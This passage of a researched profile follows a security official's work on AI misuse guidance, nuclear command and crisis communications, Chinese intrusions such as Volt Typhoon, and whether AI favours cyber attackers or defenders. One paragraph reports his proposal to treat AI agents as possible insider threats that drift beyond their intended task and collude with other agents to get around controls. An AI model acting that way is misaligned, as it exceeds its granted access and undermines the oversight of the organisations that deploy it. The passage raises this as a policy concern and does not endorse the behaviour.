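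The approach is most useful for models that stay on a developer's servers. Once people download a model, its developer largely loses control over the later stages, including monitoring. Kangeter acknowledges that openness limits what safeguards can do. For open models, much more therefore depends on what the developer does before release.

The last two reports dealt with compliance failure, another of the six risks. Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024), in *Navigating AI Compliance*, studied eleven failures in other industries, including the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, the Theranos blood-testing fraud and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They identified three kinds of failure:

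- **Institutional:** leaders do not create the policies or culture that compliance needs.
- **Procedural:** an organisation has a policy, but its procedures and staff training do not match it.
- **Performance:** an employee does not follow the procedure, or an automated system does not work as intended.

Lehman seems to fit the institutional kind. It kept investing heavily in risky mortgages despite clear signs that the market was worsening, and at times its leverage ratio exceeded 30 to 1. The main lesson Tkeshelashvili and Saade drew for AI was the danger of putting speed and market dominance ahead of safety.

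The cases are good illustrations, but they can't show how often cutting corners leads to disaster, because the paper covers only companies and projects that had already failed. The paper also defines compliance failure very broadly. Its definition includes breaking the law, departing from voluntary commitments, and departing from a company's confidential internal policies, which outsiders can't check.

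*Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025) followed in March 2025 with 39 ways to prevent such failures, 22 technical and 17 related to policy. It emphasised nine, including stricter measures for high-impact uses such as healthcare, stronger cybersecurity, and mandatory compliance training for staff throughout the AI supply chain. Companies and state and local governments could choose the measures that suited their needs and tolerance for risk. That makes the list easy to adopt, but a company in a hurry could choose only the easiest measures.

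### Kelly's letter on AI misuse

The best evidence of Kelly's own positions on AI in these years is the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), a letter he signed on 14 March 2025. It responds to draft NIST guidelines on the misuse of powerful foundation models. He was writing for IST and drew heavily on its reports, so the letter represents both his views and his employer's.

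Kelly wanted NIST to adopt Kangeter's seven stages instead of a scheme from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. That scheme's stages overlap and do not have to happen in order, and he thought this would make it harder to decide where a safeguard belongs.

He also warned about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. When many agents act on one another's outputs, the link between the original deployer's intent and the outcome weakens, which makes it harder to decide who is liable for any harm.

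His most unusual suggestion was that NIST treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, a term that normally refers to an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access. Kelly described agents that have permission to work inside an organisation but gradually move beyond their intended task, and perhaps collude with other agents to get around controls. In the letter, he attributed the idea to IST's early research and to conversations with experts on AI control, the study of how to restrain AI systems that may not behave as intended, though it would also come naturally to someone who had worked on counterintelligence cases. He called the subject "underdeveloped" and gave no examples of agents behaving this way.

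The letter also proposed wording for a new practice, under which organisations would keep checking how well they detect and respond to misuse, study the cases they initially missed, and share what they learned. This is sensible because a company that counts only the misuse it catches can easily overestimate its defences. The practice would help less with open models, whose developers generally cannot see how people use them. The letter did not propose that NIST restrict open releases.

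NIST's guidelines were voluntary, so Kelly also made a business case for following them. He cited a finding by the consultancy Bain that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI got twice the profit impact from their AI work. The finding is weak support for his case, because well-run companies may be better both at responsible AI and at profiting from AI.

### The Perry-Shultz Center

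On 13 March 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Reduction Initiative* page still listed Kelly as chief trust officer. By 10 July, his biography on the institute's website gave his title as president for technology and strategic stability. Strategic stability roughly means that rival powers have little reason to start or escalate a major war.

On 10 September, IST launched the Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability, with Kelly as its head. The center is named after William Perry, a former US defense secretary, and George Shultz, a former secretary of state, who both worked to reduce nuclear dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) described four areas of work for the center.

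Governments use nuclear command systems to detect an attack, make decisions about nuclear weapons and send orders. Several states are adding AI to these systems, and no shared international framework exists for doing so responsibly, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts*. One worry is that AI could leave leaders less time to decide. The institute's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* lists the project's aims, including keeping human operators involved and agreeing on standards for testing.

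**Crisis communications.** CATALINK is a design for a secure and reliable system for leaders to talk to one another in a nuclear crisis. In November 2026, IST published a related report on whether leaders can still trust the hotlines governments set up after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. *Lost Signals* (Murphy, 2026) makes political and technical recommendations for improving such links.

**US-China competition.** The Strategic Balancing Initiative studies the rivalry between the two countries in technology and industry.

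The center also talks to Chinese counterparts about the dangers of the most advanced AI models. The launch announcement did not name these counterparts or report any results from the talks.

IST's website also lists the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator under the center. It is a training program for mid-career national security professionals, and IST's *Call for Applications* (2026) invites applications for 2027 until 8 January.

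IST had already published work on AI in nuclear command systems by February 2023, six months before Kelly joined. His new job is somewhat outside his background in cybercrime and cyber policy. At the same time, IST created a separate Center for Advancing Cybersecurity and put Nicholas Leiserson, the former assistant national cyber director, in charge of it.

IST keeps most of its other AI work outside Kelly's center, including research on warning signs that people are losing control of an AI system and on how to govern models that could improve themselves. The AI Risk Reduction Initiative also appears under a separate AI heading in the site menu that accompanies IST's *Strategic Stability and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an October interview with the center's team. It is unclear whether Kelly still has a role in the initiative.

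## Public positions on Chinese cyberattacks and AI in cyber defence

Kelly gave his fullest account of the threat from Chinese hackers on 15 May 2024, when he testified as the Democrats' witness before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee. The other witnesses were Rob Joyce, the former White House cybersecurity coordinator; William Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence; and Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of the security firm Mandiant.

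In his written statement, Kelly (2024) described himself as the "principal author" of PPD-41, a stronger claim than IST's description of his role as "instrumental". This is his own account, but he gave it in formal testimony to Congress. He also said he had retired from the FBI nearly a year earlier, which fits summer 2023.

### Chinese theft and Volt Typhoon

The statement covered two kinds of Chinese hacking, the older of which is theft. Hackers steal an American company's designs, a Chinese firm makes the same product more cheaply, and the American company goes out of business. Kelly called this "rob, replicate, and replace", a phrase he borrowed from John Demers, a former assistant attorney general. He added that Chinese technology exports can also let Beijing spy on their users or cut off a service in a crisis.

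Kelly worried more about the newer kind of attack. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water networks, including some on Guam, which has major US military bases. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript *Red Alert* (2024), the group is there to keep access for later use, not to steal information. Some Chinese groups had stayed inside networks for up to five years.

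Chinese hackers are hard to find because they use few tools that look suspicious. In a technique called living off the land, they work with the ordinary administrative programs already on a system. Carmakal said they also route their traffic through hijacked home equipment. As a result, someone breaking into a Virginia company can look like an employee logging in from a house in Virginia.

Kelly based his explanation of the purpose of these intrusions on the US intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment and on warnings from CISA and the FBI. The agencies believed that China wanted to be able to slow American decisions, cause panic and interfere with troop deployments. Kelly said more bluntly that Beijing was preparing to use the threat of infrastructure failure to keep the United States from acting "when the Chinese military tries to invade Taiwan".

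The access is well established, but the intention is partly inferred from the choice of targets. Carmakal had seen Chinese hackers gain extensive access to American organisations but had not seen them carry out deliberately destructive acts. Neither Evanina nor Joyce knew how many systems Volt Typhoon had entered. In 2025 CISA official Steve Casapulla was still unsure how much disruption the group intended, according to Scoop News Group's *Russian spies use ISPs to target embassies*. Kelly's reading is plausible because a water utility has little information worth stealing, and defenders have to plan for what the access would allow.

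### What Kelly asked for

Kelly wanted to protect electricity, water, communications and transport first because everything else relies on them. Hospitals, for example, cannot function for long without all four. These services also depend on one another. Water treatment needs electricity, and many power plants need municipal water for cooling.

Kelly gave several reasons why such services are exposed. Criminals had already disrupted them with ransomware attacks on the Colonial Pipeline, the meat company JBS and many hospitals, and he argued that if Russian gangs could do that, so could the Chinese military. He also cited patchy regulation, since traditional phone companies are heavily regulated but the cloud providers that now carry many calls and messages face very little regulation.

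Kelly's best example was hospitals, where federal privacy law protects patients' records, but someone having a heart attack cares more about whether the nearest trauma centre is accepting patients. He cited a count of 46 hospital systems hit by ransomware in 2023 and an estimate that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

In the McCrary Institute interview, about a month before the hearing, Kelly had also explained that the electricity grid used to depend on a few large power plants but now includes home solar systems, wind farms and smart meters, many of them connected to the internet, where attackers can search for them. He said some industrial equipment had been running for 10 or 20 years and couldn't take security updates. He wanted operators to hide such equipment from the public internet, or at least put a protective device in front of it.

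His testimony made these proposals:

| Problem | What Kelly proposed |
|---|---|
| Theft of American technology | Use export controls, visa bans, sanctions and diplomatic measures where prosecution is impossible or unwise |
| Dependence on Chinese products | Keep key industries such as chips, telecoms equipment and medicines in the United States and allied countries; have Congress authorise and fund the US Cyber Trust Mark |
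| Hidden access to infrastructure | Remove and publicly expose Chinese intrusions consistently, as the FBI had done with hundreds of hijacked routers |
| Uneven security rules | Have Congress create or clarify powers to set minimum standards, and give regulators enough staff and expertise |
| Hospital rules that centre on privacy | Reconsider whether the health department's powers protect emergency care |
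| Too little help outside Washington | Fund more local CISA advisers and form joint federal, state and local cyber task forces, which National Guard units could support |
| Civilian services that military bases need | Explore whether active-duty military cyber teams could help protect them |

Kelly asked less of companies, though he praised a group of technology investors for adopting voluntary security principles. He acknowledged that military protection might not work on a large scale.

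### Disagreement over minimum standards

Evanina thought it unreasonable to expect companies that meet minimum standards to defend themselves against a foreign state, and wanted the US government to do more to deter China. William Timmons, a Republican member, went further, saying no amount of spending could secure a company against a government as large as China's. He suggested that the US government compensate victims and recover the money through tariffs.

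Joyce sided with Kelly, saying he was no great fan of regulation but had come to believe in legal minimums for cybersecurity, which he compared to seat belts. He also told the House Oversight Committee that many attacks used flaws in obsolete equipment that its owners could and should have fixed. The best argument for Kelly's proposal is that minimum standards would remove many of these easy ways in, though they would not stop every Chinese intrusion. The committee majority's summary, *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024), also stressed replacing old computer systems.

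The only member who questioned Kelly, the Democrat Gerald Connolly, asked about foreign disinformation rather than Kelly's infrastructure proposals. Kelly said the government should tell social media companies when it identifies a fake account run by a foreign state. He said it should stay out of general fact-checking, but he wanted officials to correct false claims about how an election works, such as a wrong voting day.

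### Salt Typhoon and cuts at CISA

Later in 2024, another Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, became public. The hackers had broken into American telecoms companies, eight by the first official count and more later, according to The National (2025). AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, reported that in some cases they could reach the contents of calls and text messages. The campaign supported Kelly's decision to include communications among his four essential services. It also complicated his argument for regulation, because the victims included the kind of company he had called heavily regulated, and regulation helps only if the rules cover security.

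Several of his requests have fared badly. Congress does not seem to have created the broad powers he wanted for minimum standards, and the Cyber Trust Mark still has no government funding. He had asked for more CISA advisers, but the Trump administration began shrinking the agency. Former CISA director Chris Krebs considered this disarmament against foreign attacks, according to Biometric Update's *US cybersecurity at a crossroads as Trump admin rewrites federal cyber policy*. Just Security noted a proposed $14 million cut to the CISA program that coordinates cyber defence with companies.

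Progress on partnerships is more mixed. CSC 2.0 (2026), the successor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, found that CISA had deepened its work with infrastructure operators, but lapsed contracts and weaker liability protections had strained trust. The Institute for Security and Technology has taken up part of Kelly's agenda itself, with projects to strengthen water systems and to protect industrial equipment from AI-enabled attacks. Both are in Nicholas Leiserson's cybersecurity center, not Kelly's.

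### Can AI help defenders more than attackers?

In the McCrary Institute interview, Frank Cilluffo asked whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. Kelly called it "the million dollar question" and said he had heard people argue both sides. He then made a case for the defenders, using a framing he credited to friends and colleagues at Google.

The argument starts from the usual view that attackers have the advantage online, because a defender has to stop every attack when a single success is enough for the attacker. In most of military history, walls and moats helped the defender, and an attacker needed a much larger force.

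Defenders also receive far more alerts than they can read. Security teams that are always on alert eventually stop noticing warnings and burn out. Kelly's main point was that AI could turn all this data into an advantage. The alerts and records describe the defender's own network, and the defender should know better than anyone what normal activity there looks like. An AI system could study that activity, spot departures from it and respond automatically at any hour, leaving people more time for decisions that need judgement.

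This fits Volt Typhoon well because the group uses ordinary administrative tools, which may set off no conventional alarm, but its behaviour may still be unusual for the account it is using. But if intruders have been inside a network for five years, an AI system that learns what is normal from recent records may treat their activity as normal too.

Kelly was also unsure how to spread the benefit beyond well-run organisations. He suggested that defenders could form a coalition to share what worked.

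### AI and search warrants

Kelly was more cautious about police use of AI. He thought it could help investigators make better sense of evidence, but expected them to adopt it slowly because of privacy and the limits of search warrants.

Kelly gave the example of a computer that police seize in a fraud case. A forensic laboratory processes it, and an investigator searches the contents for particular terms. The warrant lets the investigator look only for evidence of the fraud. An AI tool that can read and connect everything on the machine might easily go beyond the warrant. Kelly told the McCrary Institute that he did not know what the current practice was, and he did not propose a rule.

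A company defending its own network generally wants AI to examine as much as possible, whereas a warrant exists partly to limit what the police can examine.

### IST's 2024 report

Kelly and two IST colleagues reviewed published research and questioned security companies, consultancies and threat researchers for *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (Tang, Saade and Kelly, 2024). They concluded that AI gave defenders a significant advantage in the near term, but that the longer-term outlook was uncertain and might be "dismal for poorly defended enterprises".

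The report supports Kelly's argument about alerts. Security companies were already using AI to help analysts investigate alerts, with mixed results. One respondent said its summaries ranged from "fantastic" to "junk". The report also predicted that AI would make software vastly more secure. In one government competition, AI systems found 22 flaws in widely used software and automatically fixed 15. But in a Stanford University experiment, programmers with an AI assistant wrote insecure code more often than those without one in four of five tasks.

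Kelly helped write the report, so it doesn't independently confirm what he had said earlier. Google's charitable arm paid for it, and it cites a Google paper that makes the same optimistic case. Many of the people it surveyed worked for companies that sell or use AI security tools. The evidence came largely from people with reasons to be hopeful. The conclusion may still be right, and Joyce had told the May hearing much the same thing.

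In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (November 2024), Kelly said the defenders' advantage would extend into the "short- to mid-term". He warned organisations not to take false comfort from this, because sophisticated attackers would soon overtake those that failed to use their data. He expected the arms race to continue, led mostly by private companies, and said governments would have to keep dangerous AI away from hostile states without stifling the innovation that defenders need.

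Phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money, was one of the main concerns in the report. AI makes personalised fake messages easier to produce, so Tang and colleagues recommended physical security keys and other logins that a fake website cannot capture. In May 2025 Kelly joined a conference panel on stopping phishing before it reaches users. The Institute for Security and Technology's notice, *Taking the Fight Upstream* (2025), does not include his remarks, but the topic matches his long-held view that security should not depend on ordinary users.

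### The evidence from 2026

The report found that AI was making attacks faster and larger but was not yet creating new capabilities, a finding that is now out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could also carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, CyberScoop reported.

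The model helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 22 in earlier tests with another Anthropic model, according to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). Fourteen of the 22 were serious, but the severity of the 271 was not public, so the two totals may not be directly comparable.

The hopeful view is that these flaws already existed and defenders can now find them first. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said that AI was exposing old problems more than creating new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends using AI to monitor systems constantly and repair them before attackers arrive. The US government was also considering using AI to defend critical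 infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*).

Others think that attackers will benefit first. Three prominent security specialists told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. The time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it has fallen to hours, according to a report covered by Government Technology. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* warns that repairs are lagging behind discovery, and calls the old process of finding, disclosing and patching flaws over weeks or months fundamentally broken. In June 2026, an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI capable of overwhelming government and business defences was months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*).

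This evidence is more directly relevant to the report's prediction about secure software than to Kelly's argument about alerts. Knowing their own network helps defenders notice an intruder, but it gives them no advantage in finding flaws in open-source code, which attackers can study just as easily. Defenders also have to test and install each fix on every affected machine, because an attacker needs only one that still lacks it.

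The problem is worst in the infrastructure Kelly described to Congress. Carmakal said that updates to industrial systems can take months or a year, and sometimes never happen. Finding flaws faster may endanger the operators of these systems more than it protects them, unless they can isolate the equipment, as Kelly recommended. Kelly's optimism looks most justified for large organisations with modern systems and good security teams.

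"Advantage" can mean either being ahead or benefiting more from AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) separates the two and does not predict a winner. AI could help defenders more, as Kelly expected, and still leave attackers ahead.

Kelly does not seem to have publicly revised his view since these developments. Kemba Walden, who had sat on the phishing panel with Kelly a year earlier, was openly alarmed and argued that the country was not ready for what Claude Mythos could do (Walden, 2026, *Former national cyber director*). In December 2026, Kelly's colleague Leiserson told two House Oversight subcommittees that Congress needed to help Americans "weather the coming storm" (Leiserson, 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*).
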